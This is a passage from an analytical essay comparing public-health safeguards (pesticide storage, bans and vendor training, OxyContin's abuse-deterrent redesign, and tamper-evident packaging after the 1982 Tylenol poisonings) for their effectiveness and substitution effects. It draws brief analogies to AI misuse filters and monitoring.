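A more likely reason is that the person in crisis often had the key or knew where to find it. The person who sprays the crops has to be able to open the container, and Pearson and colleagues note that families may struggle to hide the key from a vulnerable relative. Two-thirds of the pesticide patients in Noghrehchi and colleagues' hospital study were men, and their median age was 29, so many may have handled pesticides for work. This is an inference, because nobody in the trial recorded who held the key in each case. Identity checks for AI users have the same weakness when the verified user is the one who intends harm.

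By a rough calculation, the locks stopped about 12% of the people who faced them. This assumes a 7% reduction in poisonings, that 60% of the people who would have poisoned themselves faced a locked container, and that the containers caused no switching and no new harm. A 20% reduction, the most hopeful end of the interval, would mean the locks stopped a third. By comparison, at least 80% of the children who test a child-resistant cap must fail to open it.

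### The case for safer storage

The pesticide industry, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention had all promoted locked storage before the trial. It was appealing because farmers could keep using every product and manufacturers could keep selling them. Farming communities also seemed to like the idea in pilot studies in Sri Lanka, China and India. But the pilots were too small to show whether storage prevented poisonings, and the researchers' repeated visits may have encouraged people to use the locks.

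Pearson and colleagues reply that locked storage demands too much of families, who have to lock up the pesticides after every use for the rest of their lives, keep the key hidden, and replace broken locks and containers. Passive protection would require none of this.

Supporters of locked storage still have one good argument in communal lockers, which some Indian villages tried. The lockers opened only with a second person present, so nobody in a crisis could get in alone. Pearson and colleagues expect farmers to use these even less than household containers, because they would have to walk from their fields to the village centre. That seems plausible, but their trial tested only household containers. WHO has since recommended that countries with pesticide suicides ban highly hazardous pesticides.

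### Teaching shopkeepers to refuse a sale

Locked storage at home cannot stop someone who buys pesticide shortly before a suicide attempt. In South Asia, such purchases precede 15% to 20% of pesticide suicide attempts but 30% to 50% of pesticide suicides, according to *Gatekeeper training for vendors to reduce pesticide self-poisoning in rural South Asia* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2022). A measure that reached only these buyers could therefore prevent a larger share of deaths than of attempts.

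The two-hour training teaches shopkeepers to notice distress or drunkenness, ask questions that a farmer could easily answer, and refuse the sale if they are worried. Earlier research found that 72% of people who bought pesticide to harm themselves were drunk, were not farmers, or both. Researchers also considered waiting periods and identity cards for farmers, but local people preferred training.

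*Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* (Weerasinghe, Konradsen and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot of this idea with 28 sellers in 14 shops. In the three months before the training, three sellers reported refusing four sales in total. In the three months after it, 15 of the 25 sellers who could still be interviewed reported refusing 21 people in total. Based on what neighbours told them, the sellers believed they had prevented at least seven suicide attempts. They also knew of four customers they had failed to recognise as at risk, who then took the pesticide. All four had bought it in urban shops, where sellers often do not know their customers. The pilot had no control group and relied on the sellers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that they were willing to refuse sales than that they saved lives.

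Recognising a dangerous customer is harder than research on warning signs might suggest. *The role of alcohol use in pesticide suicide and self-harm*, a review, describes a study of 250 pesticide buyers. Of those who bought pesticide to harm themselves, 28% were drunk at the time, compared with 0.5% of the other customers. Among the drunk customers, 93% had bought it for self-harm. But the percentages imply that about one in five people in the study had bought pesticide for self-harm. The share is far lower in a real shop, so drunkenness would be a less reliable warning sign there.

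Suppose instead that one customer in 1,000 intends self-harm. Out of 100,000 customers, 100 would intend self-harm, and 28 of them would be drunk. About 500 of the other customers would also be drunk, so only about 5% of drunk customers would intend self-harm. Refusing every drunk customer may still be sensible, since a farmer can come back sober the next day. If an AI filter looks accurate on a test set full of harmful requests, a similarly high share of its alarms can be false in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare.

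### The trial of seller training

The main trial covers 70 administrative divisions with about 2.7 million people, 669 shops and 1,406 sellers. It uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every division eventually gets the training, in random order. Researchers compare poisonings before and after training in each division, and use the divisions still waiting to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

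The trial counts all pesticide self-poisonings, including those with products from home, which the training cannot prevent, so a benefit will be hard to detect. The researchers calculated that they could probably detect an 11.5% fall in the total. If shop purchases account for 20% of cases, sellers would have to prevent 58% of those to produce a fall that large. In the pilot, sellers had apparently stopped seven of the 11 people they later heard about, or 64%, but such a small and informal count is weak evidence of what 1,406 sellers would achieve.

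Poisonings were only about half as common as expected, so the researchers roughly doubled the number of divisions. The pandemic then stopped the work for nearly three months and forced some of the training onto video calls. Recruitment was due to finish in late 2022. The registry entry, SLCTR's *Trial of Pesticide Vendor Training to Reduce Pesticide Self-poisoning in Rural Asia* (2019), contains no results, and the researchers do not appear to have published any elsewhere, so nobody yet knows whether the training prevents poisonings. A 2024 protocol, *Exploring fidelity of enactment in a cluster randomised controlled trial*, describes a further study of whether trained sellers do what they were taught.

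### Banning the most dangerous products

Between 2008 and 2011, Sri Lanka phased out three pesticides that had caused about three-quarters of the fatal pesticide poisonings in an earlier hospital study. A ban does not depend on families hiding keys or shopkeepers judging strangers. It can save lives even if just as many people poison themselves, as long as what they take instead is less dangerous. Fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves later die by suicide, according to *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025).

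Noghrehchi and colleagues followed 79,780 self-poisoning patients at ten Sri Lankan hospitals from 2002 to 2019. After allowing for earlier trends, they found that when the bans took effect, pesticides' share of all self-poisonings dropped by 18% and the proportion of pesticide patients who died dropped by 67%. The bans seem to have worked mainly by making poisonings less deadly, as smaller paracetamol packs may have done in Britain, but the bans had a much larger effect.

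Rubbo and colleagues' review covers nine studies published since 2017, all from Asia. In the six that accounted for existing trends, pesticide suicides fell by 28% to 61%. In three of those six, total suicides also fell, by 7% to 45%. The table adds Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, which an earlier review had covered.

| Country | Fall in pesticide suicides | Fall in all suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 65% | 25% |
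| China | 60% | 45% |
| Sri Lanka | 50% | 21% |
| Taiwan | 44% | 7% |
| India | 37% | 10% |

The bans alone cannot explain the 45% fall in all suicides in China. Pesticides accounted for at most 51% of suicides in the poorer countries in the review. At that share, removing 60% of pesticide suicides would cut the total by about 31%. The country's rapid urbanisation may also have contributed.

The evidence for bans generally comes from weaker study designs than the evidence against locks. No government assigned bans to regions at random, and only one of the nine studies had a low risk of bias on every measure. The papers are also less independent than their number suggests. Michael Eddleston and David Gunnell, for example, worked on the storage trial, the seller trial and the review of bans. But similar falls in several countries at different times are unlikely to be a coincidence.

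Steeg and colleagues examined existing reviews and concluded that bans are the most effective restriction on pesticides. One of those reviews found that bans worked better than licensing. Another looked at measures short of a ban, and its only adequately sized study found no reduction in self-poisoning. That study is probably the locked-storage trial, so it should not count as separate evidence.

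### Whether people switched to other methods

If nobody switched to another method, the percentage fall in all suicides should roughly equal pesticides' earlier share of suicides multiplied by the percentage fall in pesticide suicides. This gives 29% for Bangladesh, where researchers found a 25% fall, and 5% for Taiwan, where the fall was 7%. The calculation is crude because suicide rates change for many other reasons, but large-scale switching looks unlikely in either country.

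Some people did switch to other methods. Steeg and colleagues report that suicides by another method rose in India, and that there were some longer-term increases in Taiwan. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48% after regional bans, while suicides overall rose by 3%.

*Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest recent follow-up of a ban, in South Korea. The government acted mainly because of other health concerns and decisions in the European Union, not to prevent suicide. Pesticide suicides averaged 244 a month before the restrictions began in late 2011 and 81 a month over the following 12 years. They had already been falling, so Kim and colleagues estimate that the ban itself reduced them by 48%, preventing about 10,800 deaths. The confidence interval runs from a slight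 increase in deaths to nearly 30,000 prevented. The fall was gradual, as one would expect if farmers were using up old stock.

Kim and colleagues make a persuasive case that South Korea's pesticide ban did not lead to large-scale substitution of other suicide methods, though the size of its benefit remains uncertain. The country averaged about 1,120 suicides a month in both periods, and deaths by another method rose steeply. But that rise began in 2008, more than three years before the ban, and mostly involved younger people. More than half of those who died by pesticide were 65 or older, compared with 7% of those who died by the other method. Kim and colleagues also found that total suicides fell relative to their earlier trend.

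In Sri Lanka, medicines' share of self-poisoning admissions rose after the bans, though Noghrehchi and colleagues say the rise may partly be coincidence. National records show no lasting switch from pesticides to medicines. Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues found in *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (2025) that hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning fell by 58.5% between 2012 and 2017, and that admissions for poisoning with medicines also fell. However, suicides among Sri Lankan men have been rising since 2016, largely by a method that does not involve poison and that hospital records would miss. This rise started several years after the main bans, so they are unlikely to be the only cause, but researchers have not ruled out delayed substitution.

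### Bans on the wrong products

Sri Lanka banned four more pesticides between 2013 and 2016, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. These were much less toxic than the first three. Self-poisonings did not fall, and Noghrehchi and colleagues found that the proportion of pesticide patients who died roughly doubled compared with just before these bans. They suspect some people took more toxic products that were still on sale. National figures show a smaller rise, to a peak 60% below the highest level before the first bans.

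Between 1987 and 2010, Taiwan banned several pesticides but not the one used in many of its suicides, and suicides did not fall. They fell only after it banned that pesticide in 2018. Regulators therefore need to know which products are causing deaths before they choose what to ban. Sri Lanka had that information for its first round of bans because researchers had been recording hospital cases for years.

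### Changing the formula of one weedkiller

Another option is to keep a dangerous weedkiller on sale but add an ingredient meant to reduce how much of the poison the body absorbs. Pearson and colleagues report that the additive had only a modest effect, and that a published commentary called it the wrong approach because regulation was more likely to work. Like the bitter chemical in antifreeze, the additive acts only after somebody has swallowed the product. It may somewhat improve a patient's chance of survival, but the product still contains the original poison.

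Japan made a bigger change in 1986, when it restricted a concentrated weedkiller and replaced it with a weaker mixture. Pesticides accounted for 8.6% of Japanese suicides in 1985 and 0.7% in 2019. The study behind these figures did not adjust for earlier trends, so it cannot show how much of the decline was due to the weaker mixture.

### Crop yields and costs

Pearson and colleagues cite research that found pesticide bans had little or no effect on yields in Sri Lanka, and Noghrehchi and colleagues say that targeted bans have no apparent effect on farming costs or output. These findings weaken the main practical argument for keeping the most dangerous products on sale, which is that farmers might reasonably fear smaller harvests without them. However, national totals can hide losses among farmers who grow particular crops.

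Rubbo and colleagues suggest that the replacements for Sri Lanka's banned pesticides may have cost more, so families bought less and kept less at home. That would help explain why admissions fell as well as deaths, but it would also mean that part of the benefit came from higher costs for some farmers.

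## The abuse-deterrent version of OxyContin

In most of the Asian countries that banned dangerous pesticides, too few people switched to other suicide methods to cancel the benefit. The redesign of OxyContin, an American opioid painkiller, is the main example of a safeguard whose benefit was cancelled by switching. In 2010 the manufacturer replaced the drug with a version harder to misuse. Misuse fell, but some people who depended on the drug turned to heroin. Heroin deaths then rose enough that researchers found no overall drop in overdose deaths.

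### Purpose of the redesign

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each tablet holds a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it over 12 hours, which suits patients in constant pain. But people could tamper with the original tablet to get the whole dose at once, often to snort or inject it, which made addiction and fatal overdose more likely. By 2010 OxyContin had annual sales of more than $3 billion and was among the most widely misused opioids in the United States.

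The FDA approved a new version of OxyContin in April 2010. It relieves pain as well as the old one when swallowed whole, but is much harder to tamper with. Drugs of this kind are called abuse-deterrent opioids. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on 5 August, without public notice, and shipped only the new ones from 9 August.

The new tablet added friction but did not block abuse completely, since some users found ways around it. It also did not stop people from swallowing too many tablets. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, which covers a Canadian debate about making abuse-deterrent opioids compulsory, notes that snorting or injecting tablets played no part in most Canadian opioid deaths. Even a perfect deterrent could therefore have prevented only a minority of those deaths.

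### The fall in misuse

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014 in the main national drug survey. It also describes a small survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes about how they had responded to the new tablet. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that group, or about 23% of everyone asked, had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether. People in treatment are probably more dependent than the average user, so the shares who switched may be lower among users in general.

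### Comparing states with more and less misuse

The new tablet reached every state at once, so no state could serve as a control group. Alpert and colleagues instead relied on the fact that the change mattered more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. In the years before the change, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

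1. They measured each state's OxyContin misuse from 2004 to 2009. If the redesign pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should later have risen most in the states with the most misuse.
2. They checked that these states had not already been on a different path. Before 2010, a state's OxyContin misuse had almost no correlation with its heroin death rate, and heroin deaths followed similar trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states.
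3. They checked that the redesign had affected the high-misuse states more. Misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been highest, and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been lowest.
4. They compared the growth in heroin deaths after 2010, allowing for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

By 2013, each extra percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the reformulation predicted about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. A state with 1% misuse would therefore have had about 1.25 more deaths per 100,000 than a state with 0.5%. That gap is large because the average heroin death rate before the reformulation was about 1 per 100,000.

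The test assumes that, without the new tablet, heroin deaths in states with high and low OxyContin misuse would have kept following similar trends. Nobody can prove this, but two further checks support it. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths once Alpert and colleagues accounted for OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths showed little sign of the same pattern.

Alpert and colleagues also estimate that the redesign caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The heroin death rate doubled in those years, and they calculate that it would have risen by 21% without the redesign. Their estimate relies on a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the finding that high-misuse states fared worse.

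They found no significant change in overdose deaths from all drugs combined. The estimates leaned towards an increase but were too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

### Dating the change to a month

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested every possible turning point in monthly data from 2009 to 2011 and picked the one that fitted best. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, the month of the switch, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids they examined had a significant downturn in the third quarter of 2010, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely cause.

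They then used data from 2008 and 2009 to divide the states into four groups, according to whether each was above or below the median for oxycodone shipped per person and for the heroin death rate. They used the heroin death rate as a rough guide to how easily people could buy heroin. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, and fastest in states above the median on both measures.

The groups differed more in their combined death rate from heroin and other opioids. Growth in this rate slowed after the switch in three of the groups, but not in the states with both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market. Among states with heavy oxycodone use, the difference between those with and without an established heroin market was statistically significant. The new tablet may therefore have saved lives where heroin was scarce, but not where it was common.

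For the country as a whole, the results from Evans and colleagues are consistent with a heroin death replacing each opioid death that the new tablet prevented, but also with a small net benefit. Their conclusion that the replacement was one-for-one is therefore a little too strong.

### How a minority of users could cancel the benefit

Although most people who misuse painkillers never take heroin, switching to heroin could cancel the whole benefit because heroin users are more likely to die. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin.

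At those rates, if 1,000 people stop misusing painkillers, 1.5 fewer will die each year. But if 300 of them take up heroin, about 1.5 of those 300 will die each year, which cancels the benefit. In the survey, 23% of users switched to heroin, not far below the break-even point of 30%. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered people in treatment while the death rates are averages for all users.

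When the substitute is more dangerous than the original, the extra deaths count as offset, and the barrier can leave people worse off than having no barrier at all.

### Other explanations for the heroin deaths

The strongest objection is that the heroin trade was changing anyway. Mexican suppliers had been moving into suburbs and rural areas, and the price of a gram of pure heroin, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012. A 2016 review argued that the redesign could not be the main cause of the heroin epidemic because heroin use had started to rise before 2010.

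Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain the much sharper rise after 2010. They also found that heroin prices did not fall more in states with more OxyContin misuse. But price is an incomplete measure, since a dealer who delivers to the door can attract new customers without charging less. The new tablet probably gave people a reason to switch to heroin, while cheap heroin made switching easy.

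Another possible explanation for the rise in heroin deaths is Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids freely, including to visitors from other states. A quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments went to Florida in 2009, many of them to these clinics. The state shut many of the clinics down around the time OxyContin was reformulated, but most of the crackdown came in the second half of 2011, after heroin deaths had begun to climb. Alpert and colleagues also got a similar result when they left Florida out. Evans and colleagues found that by the end of 2014 heroin deaths had multiplied by 4.5 in states whose residents seem to have used the clinics and by 3.5 elsewhere. The crackdown may therefore have added to the rise, but it cannot account for most of it.

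State figures also don't track individuals, so they can't show whether the people who died from heroin had ever taken OxyContin. The survey of users in treatment and the national drug survey help fill this gap. In the national survey, 79% of recent heroin users said they had started misusing painkillers before they started using heroin. Neither survey links a particular death to the new tablet.

The two studies are not fully independent, because both use national death records and examine the same event. But they measured states' exposure to the change in different ways and their results still agreed, so a statistical fluke is unlikely.

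### Purdue's studies and the FDA's 2020 review

The FDA required Purdue to study what the new tablet had achieved. The Hospitalist (2020), a medical news site, summarises the four studies.

| Data | Result | FDA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people with possible drug problems | Snorting and injecting fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids | Misuse by these routes fell, but the evidence on overall misuse was not compelling |
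| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Calls about intentional OxyContin exposures fell by up to 28% | Unclear whether the new tablet was the cause |
| 63,528 people entering treatment | OxyContin misuse fell by up to 27% relative to other opioids | Mixed results |
| Insurance claims for 297,836 patients given OxyContin and 659,673 given another opioid | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | Unclear whether overdoses fell |

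The FDA gave its view of the first study in a presentation to its outside advisers, which the campaign group Public Citizen quoted in its testimony. Purdue argued that overdoses had fallen among patients prescribed OxyContin and no other opioid. FDA staff agreed but said few patients fitted that description, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020).

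In September 2020 the advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting. Only two thought it had reduced overall opioid misuse, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. Several complained that too much else had changed at the same time. Opioid prescriptions, for example, peaked in 2012 and had fallen by 41% by 2019. The FDA said it was unclear whether the redesign had any net benefit for public health, as Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reports.

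These findings are compatible with the state comparisons, because a deterrent can make one tablet harder to snort or inject while total deaths stay the same. One adviser, the pain specialist Michael Sprintz, worried that the label could give doctors "a false sense of security". This is the lulling effect again, and the advisers had no direct measurement of it, just as there was none for safety caps.

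### Fentanyl and deaths up to 2017

*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the state comparison to 2017 and found that the harms grew with time. Economists had hoped that the benefits would grow instead, as fewer people started misusing OxyContin. The link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths kept strengthening until 2016. From 2013, deaths involving fentanyl and other synthetic opioids also rose faster in the states where misuse had been high. By 2017, a state whose earlier misuse rate had been 0.23 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 4.7 more overdose deaths from all drugs per 100,000 people.

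Powell and Pacula think the new tablet sent so many customers to illegal dealers that it changed the market. They think suppliers met the extra demand by mixing cheap fentanyl into heroin and later into other drugs. Cocaine deaths fit this account because they rose faster in high-misuse states only when the person had also taken a synthetic opioid.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the redesign added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people nationally in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, which would mean that it more than doubled the 2017 death rate. Like the 80% figure for heroin, this estimate relies on a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse. It also implies that overdose deaths would have gradually declined after 2010 without the new tablet, and Powell and Pacula acknowledge that this decline may come from extrapolating too far from the data. Fentanyl could also have reached some states early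 for reasons unrelated to the redesign, and states with high OxyContin misuse already had more synthetic-opioid deaths before 2010. The evidence that the harm grew is fairly good, but the 11.6 figure is too uncertain to treat as an actual death toll.

### Opana ER

A deterrent seems to have changed how people took a second painkiller, Opana ER. In 2012 its manufacturer, Endo, introduced a version meant to resist snorting and injecting. The FDA allowed its sale but refused to let Endo describe it as abuse-deterrent, because the data did not show that it would meaningfully reduce misuse.

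After the change, people who misused Opana ER shifted from snorting it to injecting it, the FDA (2017) said when it asked Endo to withdraw the drug. The agency linked the injections to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a dangerous blood disorder. Its advisers had voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The FDA had never before tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the consequences of misuse. Endo agreed a month later (Brennan, 2017).

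The new version appears to have hindered snorting more than injecting. It would have looked like a success in a test that measured only snorting, even though infections can spread between people who inject.

### People not yet dependent and people already dependent

The new OxyContin was most likely to help people who were not yet dependent. Someone who misuses painkillers occasionally may give up when a tablet becomes awkward to snort, because they have no withdrawal symptoms pushing them to find a dealer. In the national survey from late 2010 to 2014, fewer than 1% of people who had misused painkillers in the past year said they had ever used heroin.

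It is still unknown whether the tablet kept many people from becoming dependent. Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* calls its effect on addiction the "million-dollar" question that Purdue's studies left open. Powell and Pacula found that first-time treatment admissions rose in the states most exposed to the change, where they should have fallen if fewer people were becoming dependent. This evidence is imperfect because people may seek treatment years after becoming dependent and some states report admissions inconsistently. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that the redesign might eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year. They warn that this could take a decade or more, because fatal heroin overdoses typically happen five to ten years after a person starts using the drug.

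The harm fell mainly on people who were already dependent and could easily buy heroin. The new tablet took away their usual supply while they still craved opioids, so they turned to sellers whose product had no reliable strength or ingredients. An AI company that restricts its model may similarly push determined users towards open-weight models that nobody monitors.

Alpert and colleagues argue for treating addiction, for instance with medication, because treatment reduces demand for every opioid. They also suggest that restricting both a drug and its substitutes might work better than changing a single product. Purdue switched to the new version without announcing it, so doctors and clinics could not prepare for patients who were about to lose their supply.

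## Tamper-evident packaging after the 1982 Tylenol murders

Since 1982 the United States has required most non-prescription medicines to come in packaging that shows whether someone has tampered with it. The redesigned OxyContin tablet hindered the person taking it, whereas this packaging relies on the potential victims, usually strangers to the poisoner, to spot the danger. Poisoned capsules still killed people in 1986 and 1991. Many buyers miss the signs of tampering, and fatal attacks are so rare that nobody can say how many the packaging has prevented.

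### Seven deaths in Chicago

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking cyanide-laced capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol. Investigators concluded that someone had added the poison after the bottles reached stores. The packaging met every federal requirement of the time, but it was not designed to show tampering.

Sneden's 1983 Michigan State University thesis, *Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging*, reports that the manufacturer, a division of Johnson & Johnson, first recalled about 93,000 bottles and within a week was recalling about 31 million. Tests on recalled bottles found two more that contained cyanide, so the recall may well have saved lives.

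No one has been charged with the murders. In September 2026, investigators identified a man found dead in Idaho in 1982 and examined his possible ties to the case, but they had not established a clear link, according to KSBY's *Man investigated for possible ties to Tylenol murders identified after 44 years* (2026).

Congress responded in October 1983 with the *Federal Anti-Tampering Act*, a law against tampering with consumer products. Under the U.S. Code, an attempt can bring ten years in prison, and tampering that kills someone can bring a life sentence.

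### What the packaging rule requires

The FDA issued its packaging rule in November 1982, and it was fully in force by February 1984. The current version, *Tamper-evident packaging requirements for over-the-counter (OTC) human drug products*, appears in the federal regulations as 21 CFR 211.132. A tamper-evident package must have at least one indicator or barrier that, if broken or missing, can reasonably be expected to show buyers that someone has tampered with it. A printed seal around the neck of a bottle is one example. The design must be distinctive so that nobody can copy it with commonly available materials.

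The label must also describe each of these features where the description will remain if the seal is removed. Otherwise, a buyer who had never seen the intact package might not realise that anything was missing. The rule exempts skin products, toothpaste, insulin and lozenges.

### Detection instead of obstruction

A child-resistant cap works by keeping the child out. A tamper-evident seal does little to stop a skilled adult from opening the package, but it gives the buyer a chance to notice that someone has. How often it prevents a poisoning therefore depends more on the buyer's attention than on the attacker's persistence. Monitoring the users of an AI model similarly relies on detection.

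The FDA at first called this packaging "tamper-resistant". *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (FDA, 1998) explains why the agency dropped the term. The old name implied that the packages were hard to breach, but some common packaging features are not. It is harder to breach them without leaving visible signs, but those signs protect only people who look for them.

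One member of the public asked the FDA to require packaging that actually resisted tampering. The agency thought this impractical, because elderly and disabled people might avoid medicines they could not easily open. Another objected that the rule shifted the burden from the industry to "unsuspecting sick and poor consumers". The FDA replied that no package is tamper-proof, so buyers must take some responsibility for protecting themselves. That is true, but it also means that a seal is not passive protection, because the buyer has to check every new package even though almost all of them will be safe.

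Tamper-evident seals can also protect people who never check them. If one buyer reports a broken seal, a recall can reach others before they take the medicine. In 1982, the first warning was the deaths. The risk of discovery may deter some attackers too, but nobody has measured this effect.

### The poisonings of 1986 and 1991

Three more fatal incidents followed within nine years, all of them involving capsules.

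| Year and place | Product | Deaths | Tampering rule for capsules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, Chicago area | Tylenol | 7 | None |
| 1986, New York State | Tylenol | 1 | At least one protective feature |
| 1986, Washington State | Excedrin | 2 | At least one protective feature |
| 1991, Washington State | Sudafed | 2 | Two features, or one if the capsules themselves were sealed |

In the New York case, investigators found a second poisoned bottle in another shop five days after the first death, according to NZPA-AP's *Pain-killer sales stopped*. The two Washington cases were different. Courts convicted a woman whose husband was one of the two people killed in 1986, and a man whose wife was the intended victim in 1991 and survived. Strangers died in both cases.

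The 1991 deaths are the clearest evidence of the rule's weakness. The FDA had tightened the requirements for capsules a year earlier, and the Sudafed packages met the new standard. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) calls the visible signs of tampering "both numerous and conspicuous", but three people still took the capsules.

### How often buyers notice

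In 1983, Sneden showed consumers 11 kinds of package, some untouched and some that he had tampered with and repaired, and asked whether each one had been tampered with. 75% of the consumers gave the wrong answer for the repaired packages, and 30% did for the untouched ones. If everyone answered yes or no, people suspected about 25% of the repaired packages and 30% of the untouched ones, which is no better than guessing.

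*An Evaluation of Tamper-Resistant Packaging* (Iwaszkiewicz, 1991), another Michigan State thesis, reports interviews with 96 people about five kinds of protective feature. For each kind, 48 people inspected a package that had been tampered with and the other 48 inspected an untouched one. Depending on the feature, between 1 and 29 of the 48 people with the tampered package noticed the tampering before opening it, and between 1 and 41 did after opening it. Many of those who missed it had looked in the right place. Only 10% to 34% said they had used the printed message about the feature to help them decide.

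These conditions were favourable because the interviewer pointed out each feature and asked directly about tampering, and people spent an average of about 19 minutes inspecting three packages. Ordinary shoppers look at a package for a few seconds. Other researchers at Michigan State tracked the eyes of 61 people who had ten seconds to look at a painkiller's label. More than 80% never looked at the tamper-evidence statement, and nobody mentioned it afterwards.

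But a real attacker may be clumsier than a packaging student. Iwaszkiewicz warns that his detection rates would change with the tamperer's skill, so we can't tell from either thesis what share of real attacks buyers would notice.

A low rate of detection could still protect a group. If eight people bought poisoned bottles and each had a 25% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice is 90% (1 − 0.75⁸). At one in 48, the lowest rate in Iwaszkiewicz's experiment, that chance falls to about 16%. Both figures assume that the buyers notice independently, and a recall would help only if somebody reported the problem before the others took the capsules. A genuine warning may also be hard to distinguish from false alarms if buyers are as suspicious of untouched packages as Sneden's volunteers were.

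In 1994 the FDA suggested that it could set a performance standard based on how likely buyers were to recognise signs of tampering within a given time, similar to the panel tests for child-resistant caps. The agency dropped the idea in 1998, arguing that such a standard might rank technologies prematurely and that flexibility would encourage innovation. The rule therefore requires manufacturers to use packaging that visibly shows tampering, but does not require them to test whether buyers notice it.

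The change of name probably did little to fill that gap. Packaging World reported that the manufacturers' trade association knew of no evidence that either term measurably affected buyers. The FDA acknowledged in 1994 that its strategy rested on assumptions about how people buy and take medicines, and that it needed more research to check them.

### From capsules to solid tablets

After the 1986 death in New York, Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription capsules and urged customers to use caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets. The company estimated the cost at up to $150 million after tax, and other manufacturers at first refused to follow, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jitters in drug industry over new Tylenol case may be short lived*. The victim's mother called the decision "three years too late", according to Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*.

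Bristol-Myers, which made Excedrin, withdrew its non-prescription capsules that June, after the Washington poisonings. By 1994 fewer than 50 non-prescription products in the traditional two-piece capsule were still on the FDA's list, and manufacturers already sealed 75% to 90% of those. The 1998 rule required them to seal the rest.

This change protected buyers more than a seal did, because it removed the easiest target and required nothing of the buyer. Every known death from poisoned non-prescription medicine up to 1994 involved capsules. Even if capsules had made up half of all sales, the chance that all four fatal incidents would involve them by coincidence would have been one in 16. Their real share was probably smaller. More than 90% of the customers for four Bristol-Myers brands already used tablets, according to Pink Sheet's *BRISTOLMYERS DISCONTINUING OTC CAPSULE BUSINESS WITH PLANS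 TO INTRODUCE NEW CAPLET DOSAGES*.

The FDA considered banning capsules but decided against it, partly because many people find them easier to swallow and some medicines do not work well as tablets. These are reasonable arguments for keeping some capsules on sale. The agency also feared that a ban would make people assume other medicines were safe from tampering. That argument is weaker, because the 1991 victims missed conspicuous signs of tampering while capsules were still on sale, so people may not have been very vigilant to begin with.

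Washington State's health secretary also opposed a ban after the 1991 deaths. "You cannot regulate against someone who is devious and determined," she said, according to Pink Sheet. A ban would not prevent every attack, but it could make attacks less common or less deadly. An attacker could have switched to food or another kind of medicine instead, and nobody has good data on how often that happened.

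### Copycats, threats and hoaxes

According to Time, authorities counted 270 product-tampering incidents in the month after the Chicago murders. These ranged from pins in Halloween sweets to poisoned painkillers. The copycat incidents that Sneden reviewed injured several people but killed no one.

*Product Tampering* (Lance, 1988), an article for an FBI journal, reports that the FDA dealt with nearly 1,700 cases in 1986. That is about 140 a month, roughly half the rate of late 1982, but tampering itself may not have halved. The 1982 rate comes from a month of national panic, and the 1986 count includes hoaxes. Lance notes that people who threatened to tamper with a product rarely did so. News coverage can encourage real attacks, but it also makes people more likely to report an odd-looking packet, so a rise in reports does not show how much tampering is going on.

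A seal can't stop somebody from phoning a shop with a threat or lying about what they found in a bottle, and such hoaxes can do a lot of damage. Procter & Gamble withdrew a brand of aspirin capsules in 1986 after a poisoning hoax caused sales to collapse.

Seals work only if people check them, so nearly everyone who commented on the FDA's 1998 rule wanted a campaign to teach buyers what to look for. But the agency worried that too much attention to tampering might inspire more of it or frighten people away from medicines they needed.

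### Why nobody can measure the benefit

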